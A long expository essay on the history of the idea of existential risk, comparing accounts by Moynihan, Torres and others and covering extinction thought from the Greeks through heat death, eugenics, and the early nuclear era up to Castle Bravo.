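# How the idea of existential risk has changed: what was added, what was replaced and what came back

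## What it would mean for the idea to accumulate or be replaced

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, a large asteroid impact and advanced artificial intelligence that escapes human control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its best-known definition in 2002, and a small academic field has grown up around it since. The worry behind the term is older, but until the 19th century almost nobody in the West believed that humanity could die out, as the philosopher and historian Émile Torres recounts in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025). What people feared and what they thought they stood to lose have changed several times since. Historians of the idea disagree about whether each new view kept the one before it, absorbed it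 or replaced it.

An existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, of which extinction is the plainest kind. Another is a collapse from which civilisation could never rebuild, which would leave people alive but with most of their prospects gone. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover, and authors usually define it by a threshold of damage. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, which today would be about 800 million people. The influenza of 1918, which by common estimates killed around 50 million people, passes the lower threshold, but it killed less than a tenth of humanity and was not an existential catastrophe.

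Even "human extinction" has more than one meaning. Some writers mean the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Others, as Torres points out, also count as human any successors the species might have, including artificial ones. If engineered descendants or machines replaced *Homo sapiens*, humanity would be extinct in the first sense but not the second, so two people who both oppose human extinction can disagree about whether to prevent that replacement.

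### The parts of a framework

The idea of existential risk has several parts, which can each have their own history. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by two of its researchers, distinguish approaches by their definitions of key terms, the values that motivate the work, their systems of classification and their methods. Together, these four make up a framework. The list of dangers is another part of the idea, since it can grow or shrink while the framework stays the same.

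Nuclear war shows what each part of the idea does. The list of risks only has to include it. The definition determines whether a war that a tenth of humanity survived would count. Values give the reason for dreading it, which may be the deaths of billions or the loss of all later generations. A classification might group it with hostile acts, sudden endings, or failures of the political institutions that allowed it. Methods for studying it range from modeling soot in the upper atmosphere to surveying experts.

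These parts have changed separately. Bostrom's 2002 paper introduced a new definition and a new way of sorting the risks, but by Beard and Torres's account the scholars who took it up largely fell back on the method of the worried scientists before them. They would name a trigger, trace the chain of causes from it to disaster, and look for a link to cut. Some later researchers rejected that method, but Bostrom's definition stayed popular. A newly suspected disease, for example, can also join the list of dangers without any change to the definition, and a new definition can change the list even if the dangers in the world stay the same.

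### Four patterns of change

Addition is the simplest case, in which something new joins the old and the old stays in use. When Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay discovered argon in 1894, it did not fit anywhere in the periodic table. Chemists eventually added a column for argon and its related gases, while elements such as iron and hydrogen kept their places.

An old idea is absorbed when it survives as a special case of a broader one. Newton's formula for momentum, mass times velocity, reappears in Einstein's relativity multiplied by 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where *v* is the speed of the object and *c* is the speed of light. For an airliner, that factor differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion, so engineers still use Newton's formula.

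When an idea is replaced, the people who used it give it up. Chemists in the middle of the 18th century explained fire by phlogiston, a substance they thought left a material as it burned. Antoine Lavoisier argued that a burning material instead combines with oxygen. Within a generation most chemists agreed with him, and chemistry did not keep the phlogiston theory even as a special case of a later one.

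A revival brings back an idea that had dropped out of use, often under a new name. In 1912, for example, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, partly because nobody could name a force strong enough to push a continent through the ocean floor. Evidence from the sea bed then revived it as plate tectonics, with a different mechanism.

Telling these patterns apart in a historical record requires checking at least the old term, the old claim, and how later authors cite it.

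| Pattern | Is the old term still in use? | Do people still believe the old claim? | How do later authors cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Yes, in its old sense | Yes | Beside the new work, as a source on its own subject |
| Absorption | Yes, often for one case among several | Yes, within limits | As an early or partial statement |
| Replacement | Only in histories, or with a new meaning | No, and former believers have given it up | As a mistake, or not at all |
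| Revival | After a gap, or under another name | Again, after a period of disbelief or neglect | After a gap; sometimes not at all, if they reached it independently |

Counting words is the easiest check, but also the most likely to mislead. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, reports that a search of JSTOR, a database of scholarly publications, returned 66,809 results for "human extinction" and little more than 100 for "existential risk". Anyone who dated the subject by the newer phrase would miss most of what scholars had written about it. But the larger figure exceeds the 43,926 results for "genocide", which suggests that the search also counted texts where "human" and "extinction" merely appear on different pages.

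Modern readers can also see an idea in old sentences that the writers never had. In August 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned that unless mankind acquired some common sense "we shall all perish", which a modern reader takes as a warning of extinction. But Torres (2023) notes in *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* that Russell's worst case, described later in the same text, was a world of small farming communities cut off from one another. Torres uses this kind of reading to date the fear that humanity might exterminate itself to 1954. References to human extinction are very rare in the archives before that year and common immediately after it.

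Belief is harder to track, especially in a field that grows quickly. An idea may become a minority view because newcomers hold a different one, even though none of its first supporters has dropped it. In that case, the people in the field have changed, but the idea is replaced only when its supporters change their minds. Checking for that requires comparing what the same people wrote early and late.

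### Kuhn's paradigms

Much of this argument borrows its vocabulary from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientific knowledge accumulates from one generation to the next, as textbooks tend to present it, only during quiet periods. In those periods, a scientific community shares a paradigm, an admired achievement that serves as a model, along with the concepts, methods and standards that determine which problems deserve work and what a solution looks like. Results that do not fit the paradigm also accumulate. If these become too many or too awkward, the community may adopt a rival paradigm. Its members then ask different questions, drop some that their teachers thought important, and use old words in new senses.

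When words change meaning, it is harder to say that a new theory has absorbed an old one. Kuhn denied that Newton's mechanics is a special case of Einstein's, even though the equations agree at low speeds. Mass is conserved in Newton's theory but can turn into energy in Einstein's, so Kuhn thought the word "mass" referred to two different things and that Einstein's theory had replaced Newton's rather than absorbed it. Many philosophers think he went too far, since Einstein's theory preserves most of what Newton's got right.

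The history of existential risk contains the same puzzle. Bostrom's definition covers extinction along with other losses, so the older idea of extinction seems to survive as a special case. But Beard and Torres find that earlier writers worried about the process of dying out and the lives that would be lost, whereas Bostrom worried about the future that extinction would prevent. If they are right, the word stayed in use while the reason for caring about extinction changed. A historian who tracked only the word would conclude that Bostrom's framework absorbed the older idea, while one who tracked the values might conclude that the new reason replaced the old one, or was added to it if both remained in use.

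### Three accounts of the history

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, describes the history of existential risk as a long discovery. In his account, thinkers before the Enlightenment assumed that nothing of value could vanish for good, because it would return elsewhere or a higher power would preserve it. The sciences overturned that assumption over several centuries; in *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), Moynihan mainly credits the study of the earth, of populations and of probability. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a summary that accompanies an interview with him, describes a "gradual realisation" that humanity could end, that its end would matter enormously, and that people could influence whether it happened. The publisher of *X-Risk*, Moynihan's book-length account, presents today's research as the continuation of a project more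 than two centuries old.

If the idea of existential risk accumulated, there should be many partial anticipations of it spread over a long time. Later writers should build on earlier ones, and insights should seldom be lost. A long period in which informed people understood the danger and then forgot it would count against Moynihan's account.

He was close to the field he wrote about, having worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded. He told Hear This Idea that many historians use the past to discredit present standards, and that he wanted to counter them by showing "places where clear progress has been made". A historian looking for progress may overlook what does not fit. A critic complains in the Los Angeles Review of Books article *Elites Against Extinction* that the word "eugenics" never appears in the 424 pages of *X-Risk*, although the eugenics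 movement was preoccupied with human extinction. The omission is good evidence of a gap in the book, but the claim that present-day research descends from eugenics would need separate evidence.

Torres describes a series of sudden changes rather than the gradual realization Moynihan describes. In Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), Torres counts "four major ruptures" since the middle of the 19th century, three of them within the past eighty years. Each brought a new understanding of how easily humanity might perish, and Torres calls the outlook of a period its "existential mood". The historical part of Torres (2024), *Human Extinction*, is titled "Existential Moods" and has five chapters, which is consistent with four ruptures separating five periods.

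If this thesis is right, changes in language and belief should cluster within a few years of some discovery or event. Torres reads the archives around 1954 as showing this pattern. Isolated forerunners don't contradict the thesis. Torres grants that people had long imagined deadly comets, floods and plagues, but replies that few took them seriously. Warnings that many experts accepted well before a supposed break would be much stronger evidence against it.

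Torres worked in the field before turning against a large part of it. Torres's curriculum vitae lists a 2017 introduction to existential risks, a 2019 visit as a scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and a 2021 essay called "Against Longtermism". Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do. Planet: Critical, which interviewed Torres, describes them as a former advocate of the view who became one of its most outspoken critics. Readers may want to bear this background in mind, because a history made of breaks gives longtermists a shorter pedigree than Moynihan's does, though anyone can check the dates in the archives.

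Beard and Torres cover a much shorter period, from 2002 to 2020, and divide it into three waves. The first grew out of Bostrom's work and combined transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, with a form of utilitarianism that seeks the greatest total well-being. The second came with longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. In the third, researchers draw on disaster studies and environmental science to examine how whole systems fail.

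They introduce these waves as paradigms in Kuhn's sense, but they also deny that the waves "succeeded or replaced each other" and note that many scholars moved from one to another without feeling any strong change of mind. This use of "paradigm" keeps rather little of Kuhn's concept. He thought that a mature science normally works under one paradigm at a time and that adopting a new one means abandoning the old. He saw several coexisting approaches as a sign of a young field that had not yet settled on any.

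If the waves are real units, then definitions, values, classifications and methods should change at roughly the same time, and the older approaches should keep their practitioners. The chapter's evidence on the first point is mixed, because old methods outlasted a new definition and the definition later outlasted the methods. The evidence on the second point is more favourable, but the vast majority of first-wave researchers embraced effective altruism, which looks like addition if they kept their earlier commitments and like replacement if they did not. Beard and Torres also record something close to a revival. In the 1990s the philosopher John Leslie wrote about the danger from people whose ideas might lead them to welcome the end of humanity. Interest in such people faded after 2002 and returned in the later 2010s under the name "agential risk", a term Torres proposed.

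Both authors describe themselves as researchers in the field and say they hope to keep it coherent as it diversifies. An account of coexisting waves suits that hope better than one in which each wave replaces the last. Torres gave a talk on "Three Paradigms in Existential Risk Studies" at Princeton in 2019, so that scheme predates Torres's public attack on longtermism. Because Torres contributed to two of the three accounts, agreement between those two is weaker support than agreement between unconnected authors would be.

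The accounts conflict less than their language suggests, because how fast ideas change is a separate question from whether people give up the older ones. Moynihan describes a slow discovery, but it replaced the belief that value is indestructible. The thinkers who rejected that belief did not keep it as a special case. In Torres's account the ruptures are sudden, yet the dangers accumulate across them. Physicists had concluded in the 1850s that the universe would run down into a lifeless equilibrium, and people who learned to fear nuclear fallout in the 1950s did not stop believing them. A quick change is therefore no evidence that anyone gave up the older idea. That evidence would have to come from the later writings of the people who had held it.

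## Before 1945: how human extinction became thinkable

People believed that humanity would die out long before they believed it could die out for good. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew of fossils of sea creatures on Malta and Paros. He concluded that the earth alternates between wet and dry phases, that each wet phase drowns all humans, and that people appear again when the land dries. Empedocles and the Stoics taught similar cycles. In the Stoic version, fire consumes the whole world, which then forms again. Torres writes in Salon that these thinkers believed humanity was both indestructible and destined to die out.

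Torres therefore distinguishes temporary extinction, in which a species disappears and later returns, from permanent extinction, in which it never returns. Only permanent extinction could be an existential catastrophe. Xenophanes believed that humanity had already died out and returned an infinite number of times.

### Why nothing could be lost

The cycles belong to a wider belief, which historians call the principle of plenitude. It holds that every possible kind of being exists somewhere or at some time, and that none is missing for good. Arthur Lovejoy, who wrote the principle's first history, thought that Aristotle rejected it. But in a passage that Hear This Idea quotes, Aristotle said that people had probably developed, lost and rediscovered each art and science "infinitely often". The Roman poet Lucretius expected our world to perish and, in time, be replaced.

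Anyone who believed this could see a species disappear without concluding that it was extinct. FUTURES Podcast's *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan* gives the example of a contraceptive plant that the Romans used faster than it grew. Roman naturalists recorded its disappearance, but they could suppose that it grew elsewhere or would return. Biologists now call the loss of a species from one place an extirpation, and for most of history people had no concept of any other kind of loss. The dodo died out in the 17th century, but nobody realised that it had gone for ever until about two hundred years later.

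Astronomy at first strengthened the belief. Once astronomers understood that the earth was one planet among many, they assumed the others were inhabited, since an empty world seemed a waste of God's work. They accepted that a planet or sun could be destroyed but thought it hardly mattered, because people much like us would carry on elsewhere. Moynihan calls this attitude "cosmic nonchalance" and finds it in writers from the 1600s to the mid-1700s and beyond.

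Torres gives two reasons why Christian doctrine ruled out even temporary extinction. If each person has an immortal soul, humanity cannot cease to exist. God's plan also requires people, because God must reward the righteous and punish the wicked at the Last Judgement. The apocalypse would end the present world, but everyone would live on in heaven or hell.

Moynihan (2020) notes in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, a timeline drawn from his book, that around 1300 William of Ockham and other theologians described possible worlds without any human minds. They wanted to show how freely God could have chosen what to create. They were sure that God would never make such a world, but they could describe it without contradiction. Torres compares asking a medieval Christian whether humanity could go extinct to asking whether circles can have corners, but that is too strong,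 at least for the philosophers.

### What undid the belief

Fossils first cast doubt on the belief that species could not die out. The English naturalist John Ray noticed that some fossils matched no known species, and supposed that the animals still lived in unexplored regions. This was easy to believe of shellfish, but by the 1750s naturalists had enormous bones from Siberia and North America, and animals the size of elephants were less likely to have gone unnoticed. Thomas Jefferson still expected explorers to find living mammoths in the American interior.

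In 1796 the French zoologist Georges Cuvier compared the teeth and jaws of the Siberian animals with those of living elephants, and showed that they matched neither the Indian nor the African species. The bones belonged to a species that no naturalist had seen alive, rather than to ordinary elephants that a flood had carried north. By 1800 Cuvier had identified 23 such species. Beard and Torres put his work first among their four reasons why the idea of human extinction is so recent.

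People who thought that humans stood outside nature could accept Cuvier's results without concluding that humans might go extinct. Beard and Torres credit Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with placing humans within nature. Darwin also directly contradicted the principle of plenitude by explaining "why a species when once lost should never reappear", even if the old conditions came back, because each species inherits the particular history of its ancestors and another line of descent would not repeat it. Four years later William King proposed that the fossils from the Neander valley belonged to an extinct species of *Homo*, the genus that includes humans.

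Even so, many of Darwin's readers felt safer. They took evolution for progress and expected humanity to adapt, or to give way to something better. According to Moynihan, they came to fear degeneration more than extinction. Tyler Harper, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, stresses instead that Darwin presented extinction as slow and ordinary, whereas naturalists had linked it to great upheavals, so people might now see it coming and plan against it. The eugenics movement recruited from the readers who drew up such plans.

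Torres attributes much of this change to the decline of Christian belief, first among the educated classes in the 19th century and then among the wider public in the 1960s. That decline removed an obstacle, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Greeks were not Christian and still expected humanity to return after dying out.

Moynihan argues that people also had to stop treating their values as evidence about the world. An uninhabited universe would be a waste, but it does not follow that the universe is inhabited. He sees this separation of facts from values as an achievement of the Enlightenment that culminated in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). The separation was far from complete even in that book, where Kant offers to bet everything he owns that at least one of the visible planets has inhabitants.

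In 1795 the Marquis de Sade imagined the "total extinction" of humankind and remarked that the stars would go on moving as before. He cited the naturalist Georges Buffon on species that had already perished, and added that wiping out humanity would do nature a service. In *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, Moynihan writes that this is the earliest recommendation of human extinction he knows of. He also points out that Sade had only reversed the old view, because Sade still attributed wishes to nature, in this case a wish for us to die.

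Moynihan's explanation is harder to check where it concerns how people reasoned about value than where it concerns fossils. We can date when naturalists accepted Cuvier's argument that mammoths were extinct. But the evidence for a general change in reasoning about value comes from a few famous authors who, like Kant, could hold the old and new attitudes at the same time.

### The last man in fiction

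Fiction shows what people could imagine, but not necessarily what they believed. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *The Last Man* (1805) describes a future in which humanity dwindles through infertility. The cause is natural, but Adam returns as a character and the dead rise at the end, so the story is still a Christian apocalypse.

Lord Byron dropped the religious ending. In his poem "Darkness", written in 1816 in the cold summer after the eruption of Mount Tambora, the sun goes out, the last two men die of horror at the sight of each other, and nothing follows. This is permanent extinction, more than thirty years before physicists had a reason to predict it. Yet Byron also talked with friends about a comet that would one day destroy the globe "as it often has been and will be destroyed", which is the ancient cycle again. (He wondered whether people might use steam power to hurl mountains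 at it, an early proposal for planetary defence.)

In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills everyone but the narrator by the end of the 21st century, while the animals and the landscape remain. Moynihan regards the novel as the first proper depiction of a world that continues after us. Thomas Hood published a comic poem with the same title that year. Readers evidently knew the theme well enough to enjoy a joke about it, but they did not necessarily expect extinction to happen.

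### Heat death and its changing date

In the 1770s Buffon tried to calculate when life on earth would end. He heated iron balls of different sizes, timed how long they took to cool, and scaled the result up to a globe the size of the earth. In 1778 he concluded that the planet was about 75,000 years old and would be too cold for life in roughly another 93,000. Joseph Fourier undermined this prediction in the 1820s. He calculated that heat from the interior warms the surface by only a small fraction of a degree, so the surface would stay habitable for as long as the sun kept shining.

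The threat to the sun came from the second law of thermodynamics, which physicists formulated in the early 1850s. Heat flows by itself only from hotter things to colder ones, and it can do work only while there is a difference in temperature. An engine that draws heat *Q* from a source at absolute temperature *T*₁, in surroundings at *T*₂, can turn at most *Q*(1 − *T*₂/*T*₁) into work. As the two temperatures approach each other, the available work falls to zero, although no energy has disappeared. In 1865 Rudolf Clausius introduced the name entropy for a quantity that rises by *Q*/*T*₂ − *Q*/*T*₁ when heat *Q* flows from the hotter body to the colder. If the entropy of the whole universe keeps rising, the universe must approach heat death, a uniform state in which nothing further can happen.

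Heat death followed from a law that physicists could test on steam engines, so unlike a comet strike, it did not depend on chance. Beard and Torres call it the only extinction mechanism that scientists agreed on before the second half of the 20th century.

How long the sun would keep shining depended on what powered it. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, and Hermann von Helmholtz knew of only one adequate source, the sun's slow contraction under its own gravity. The energy available is roughly *GM*²/*R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* and *R* are the sun's mass and radius. This is about 4 × 10⁴¹ joules, enough for some 30 million years at the sun's present brightness. In 1862 Kelvin wrote that sunlight would not last "many million years longer" unless there were still unknown sources of heat.

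The sun fuses hydrogen into helium, which converts about 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass into energy. If it fuses a tenth of its mass, it can shine for about 10 billion years, and nearly half of that time has passed.

| Estimate | What happens | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1778 | The earth's interior cools and its surface freezes | About 93,000 years |
| Kelvin and Helmholtz, 1850s and 1860s | The sun stops contracting and goes dark | Millions to tens of millions of years |
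| Present estimate for the earth | A brighter sun makes the surface too hot for life | About 1 billion years |
| Present estimate for the sun | The core runs out of hydrogen | About 5 billion years |
| Present estimate for the stars | The last ordinary stars burn out | About 100 trillion years |

Later physicists still held that life on earth has a limited time and that the universe is running down, but they gave up Kelvin's account of the sun and, with it, the prediction that the earth would freeze. In *The Time Machine* (1895), H. G. Wells sends his traveller 30 million years ahead to a cold beach under a dying sun. This was sound physics at the time, but the sun is actually growing slowly brighter, and the earth will overheat billions of years before the sun goes dark.

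The idea reached people who read no physics. In 1870 the American geologist Alexander Winchell described the moment "when the last man shall gaze upon the frozen Earth", bringing the novelists' "last man" into popular science. Bertrand Russell later wrote of the "vast death of the solar system" that would bury every human achievement. Torres says that the idea "spread like wildfire", while Moynihan says that it seemed too distant to be pressing. Both can be true, because people can accept that a disaster will happen without treating it as urgent if they can do nothing about it. The Russian writers Nikolai Fedorov and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky were exceptions, arguing in the 1890s that humanity could survive in the long run only by leaving the earth.

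The belief that the world repeats itself also revived, this time in mathematical form. Friedrich Nietzsche argued in the 1880s that a finite quantity of force, given infinite time, must pass through every combination again and again. In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved a similar result for idealised mechanical systems confined to a finite space: almost all of them eventually return arbitrarily close to their starting state. Anything as large as a star would take so long to do this that the forecasts above are unaffected, and nobody has shown that the theorem applies to the universe as a whole.

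### How scientists stopped worrying about comets

Around the time that physicists found one way humanity could go extinct, geologists and astronomers were abandoning another, sudden natural catastrophe. In 1773 the French astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated how likely a comet was to hit the earth, and a rumour that he had predicted the end of the world caused a panic in Paris. Pierre-Simon Laplace observed in 1796 that a small chance of collision accumulates over time. If the chance in any year is *p*, the chance of at least one collision in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so an annual chance of one in a million becomes about 63 per cent over a million years. Laplace still expected civilisation to emerge again after a collision. Cuvier thought that sudden catastrophes had repeatedly wiped out much of life on earth.

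Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology*, which began to appear in 1830, turned most British geologists against explaining the past by worldwide disasters. Lyell wanted to explain it by causes that geologists can see at work today, acting at their present strength. The floods, earthquakes and eruptions they could observe each struck a limited region, so this rule about method became a belief that worldwide disasters do not happen. Moynihan dates the change to the 1830s and Torres to about the 1850s. Lyell's book supports the earlier date for the argument, though general acceptance may have taken longer. The belief lasted until the 1980s, when evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs overturned it.

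Lyell even allowed for the old cycles. He suggested in 1830 that if the earth's climate returned to an earlier state, the iguanodon might reappear in the woods and the ichthyosaur in the sea.

People had some good reason to worry less about comets after 1770, when one passed close to the earth without any visible effect. Laplace calculated from this that its mass was less than a five-thousandth of the earth's. But a body with far less than a millionth of the earth's mass can still cause a mass extinction. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 was also evidence against the belief that disasters were only local, since it led to famine in both Europe and China, but meteorologists did not connect it with the failed harvests of 1816 until about a century later.

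This episode is hard to reconcile with a history of steady discovery, because capable scientists had identified a real danger and begun to calculate its probability, and their successors dropped the subject. Moynihan records the loss in his timeline and says that it held back research for over a century. In Salon, Torres describes those who took natural catastrophes seriously before the 1850s as a handful of doomsayers with "overactive imaginations", which does not fit Lalande or Laplace.

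### When did extinction become thinkable?

Moynihan told FUTURES Podcast that people began to worry about extinction by natural disaster around 1750. Torres writes that the idea of permanent extinction first appeared in Western thought in the 19th century, and dates the first real break with earlier thinking to the 1850s.

The texts support Moynihan's account of when the idea of human extinction first appeared. Montesquieu wrote in 1721 of humanity dying out through infertility. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach argued that our species belongs to this planet and would disappear irreversibly if the earth were destroyed. This explicit claim of permanent extinction is enough to show that the idea appeared earlier than Torres says. Sade and Byron followed, and the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon predicted that the earth would dry out and the human species would die out with it.

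Torres has the stronger argument about when the idea of human extinction gained acceptance. Moynihan writes in his timeline that many who discussed extinction in the 1750s were confident that humans would evolve again, and that belief in the re-evolution of humanlike beings was still common after the First World War. No danger proposed before the 1850s was as widely accepted as the one implied by the second law of thermodynamics. Torres uses unicorns to illustrate the difference between what is possible and what people expect, since no law of biology forbids a horned horse but nobody expects to ride one. D'Holbach had shown that extinction was possible in this sense, but Kelvin used the second law to give people a reason to expect it.

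The change was more gradual than the word "rupture" suggests. Wells wrote "The Extinction of Man" more than forty years after the second law of thermodynamics was formulated, yet he opened it by complaining that the idea of extinction "seems incredible" to people. He had nearer dangers in mind than heat death, including new diseases and rival species. His complaint suggests that readers who accepted that the sun would eventually die still thought humanity safe from everything else.

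The fear that humanity might destroy itself came later. In 1844 the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky imagined an overcrowded, exhausted humanity blowing itself up, and in 1863 Samuel Butler wrote of machines that might replace us. Moynihan finds few examples of this fear before about 1900 and many more after the First World War, including Winston Churchill's essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" (1924). None of these writers knew of a weapon that could cause human extinction.

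### The missing eugenicists

Moynihan credits the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal with first combining, around 1930, the main themes of later work on existential risk: humanity's long-term potential, the dangers to it, space settlement and the biological improvement of the species. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the far future of the universe, also looks back to Bernal and Haldane, and says that Wells and the novelist Olaf Stapledon inspired them. Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out but its descendants live on for two billion years, came out after their main books on the subject, so they probably influenced him rather than the reverse.

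Harper's complaint that Moynihan's *X-Risk* never mentions eugenics is strongest here, because it concerns the same people and even the same books. In *Daedalus* (1923), Haldane imagines growing embryos outside the womb. One passage, which he presents as an essay by a student living in the future, credits this technique with saving civilisation from "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". The passage may not state Haldane's own view exactly, but it is plainly about eugenics. Harper reports that Moynihan describes Haldane's programme as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution".

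Harper quotes many others, including the physician Caleb Saleeby, who declared in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world", and the biologist Julian Huxley, who warned in 1936 that without eugenics "humanity will gradually destroy itself". Most of these writers, however, feared the decline of a nation, a class or a civilisation, and few of them said that the species would die out. The quotations are better evidence for the fear of degeneration that Moynihan himself says displaced the fear of extinction after Darwin. Anthony Ludovici, another of Harper's examples, wanted "the survival of human life in a desirable form" and was willing to say which people made it undesirable. A history that follows the fear of extinction into the 1920s but leaves out these eugenic views gives a misleading picture of what some of its heroes wanted to save.

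Harper also calls the omission "obviously intentional", but the absence of a word cannot prove intent. He does not vilify present-day researchers, and he acknowledges that Haldane opposed imperialism and that Huxley opposed the Nazis' racial programme.

The closest thing to a reply is *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a supporter of longtermism. It accepts as "indisputable" that work against existential risks can be tied to racist or eugenic precedents. But it rejects as "farcical" the claim that transhumanism and eugenics are the same thing, and it points to the movement's roots in global health and the fight against poverty. One commenter added that preventing extinction benefits people of every race, since extinction would kill them all. These arguments concern what longtermists want today. The post does not discuss Harper's objection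 to *X-Risk*, which is about what Haldane and his contemporaries wanted in the 1920s.

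## 1945 to 1979: nuclear weapons and the first human-made routes to extinction

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb in Berkeley, California, briefly thought they had found a weapon that could kill everyone, which the anxious writers of the 1920s had lacked. Edward Teller pointed out that the explosion would heat the air beyond any temperature known on earth, which might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

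Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train across the country to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) quotes Compton's later recollection that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Hans Bethe soon estimated that ignition was very unlikely, and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945. The next year Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a secret report. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains their reasoning. A nuclear fire, like any other, spreads only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, about four million times what a carbon atom releases when it burns.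 But the nuclei share this energy with the electrons around them, and the electrons emit X-rays each time a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in what they called a safety factor:

*S* = (rate of energy loss through radiation) / (rate of energy production through fusion)

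The reaction can spread only where *S* is less than 1. Both rates rise with the square of the air's density, so *S* depends only on temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated it. Even then, the lowest value of *S* was about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees, and a bomb heats the air to only a few million. A bomb would have had to split every atom in more than a thousand tonnes of plutonium to heat a large enough ball of air to the most dangerous temperature, and the bomb tested in 1945 contained about six kilograms.

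The report still ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because its assumptions had so little experimental support. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions, without telling the young experimenters directly why. They found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed. When a radiation physicist revived the question in 1975, Bethe and others rebutted him. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Few other dangers have dropped off the list so completely. This one did because it turned out not to exist, rather than because a broader idea absorbed it or a rival replaced it.

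### Why Hiroshima caused little fear of extinction

Torres writes in Salon that almost nobody connected the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with extinction. People saw the atomic bomb as a more powerful version of existing weapons, which states might use to wreck civilisation but which would leave survivors. This view was reasonable for the weapon they knew, since each bomb had destroyed one city and the United States had only a handful more.

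*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the history of the bomb, describes more disagreement. Leading scientists and even many politicians called for international control of atomic energy or for a world government, while President Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the danger. But the post's definition of an existential threat also includes threats that demand extraordinary measures. Someone who wanted a world government to prevent the ruin of civilisation could therefore have seen the bomb as an existential threat in this sense without expecting human extinction.

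Some scientists were already thinking about the whole planet before 1954, which is better evidence against a sudden change that year. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947), a classified Los Alamos report that few people could read, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air worldwide. In early 1950, after Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, Albert Einstein warned on television that radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere might soon be able to destroy all life on earth. The physicist Leo Szilard told a radio audience much the same. Their warnings did not prompt many others, so Torres can treat them as forerunners. Still, Einstein was the most famous scientist alive, and the public could have taken up the idea four years before it did.

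### Castle Bravo and fallout

The hydrogen bomb removed the practical limit on the size of an explosion. An atomic bomb can hold only so much uranium or plutonium before the material starts a chain reaction too early. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to compress and heat a separate store of fusion fuel, and designers can keep adding fuel. In Torres's comparison, if the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton Tsar Bomba of 1961, were as tall as Mount Everest, the Hiroshima bomb would be just under nine feet tall.

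On 1 March 1954 the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb on a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but it produced 15. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, they underestimated how much the lithium in the fuel would contribute. They knew that the lithium-6, about 40 per cent of it, would yield tritium for fusion, but they treated the lithium-7 as inert. Fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, producing more tritium and releasing more neutrons. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says that exactly how the miscalculation happened was still secret sixty years later.

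Bravo's fallout was heavy partly because the fireball touched the reef, dug a crater a mile wide and carried pulverised, radioactive coral to 130,000 feet. The coarser grains fell within hours. Some landed on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, where the American authorities left the inhabitants for two days before evacuating them. Others landed on 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was outside the official danger area, and one of the men died that September. The National Security Archive points out that the Tsar Bomba had more than three times the yield but produced far less fallout because its fireball never reached the ground.

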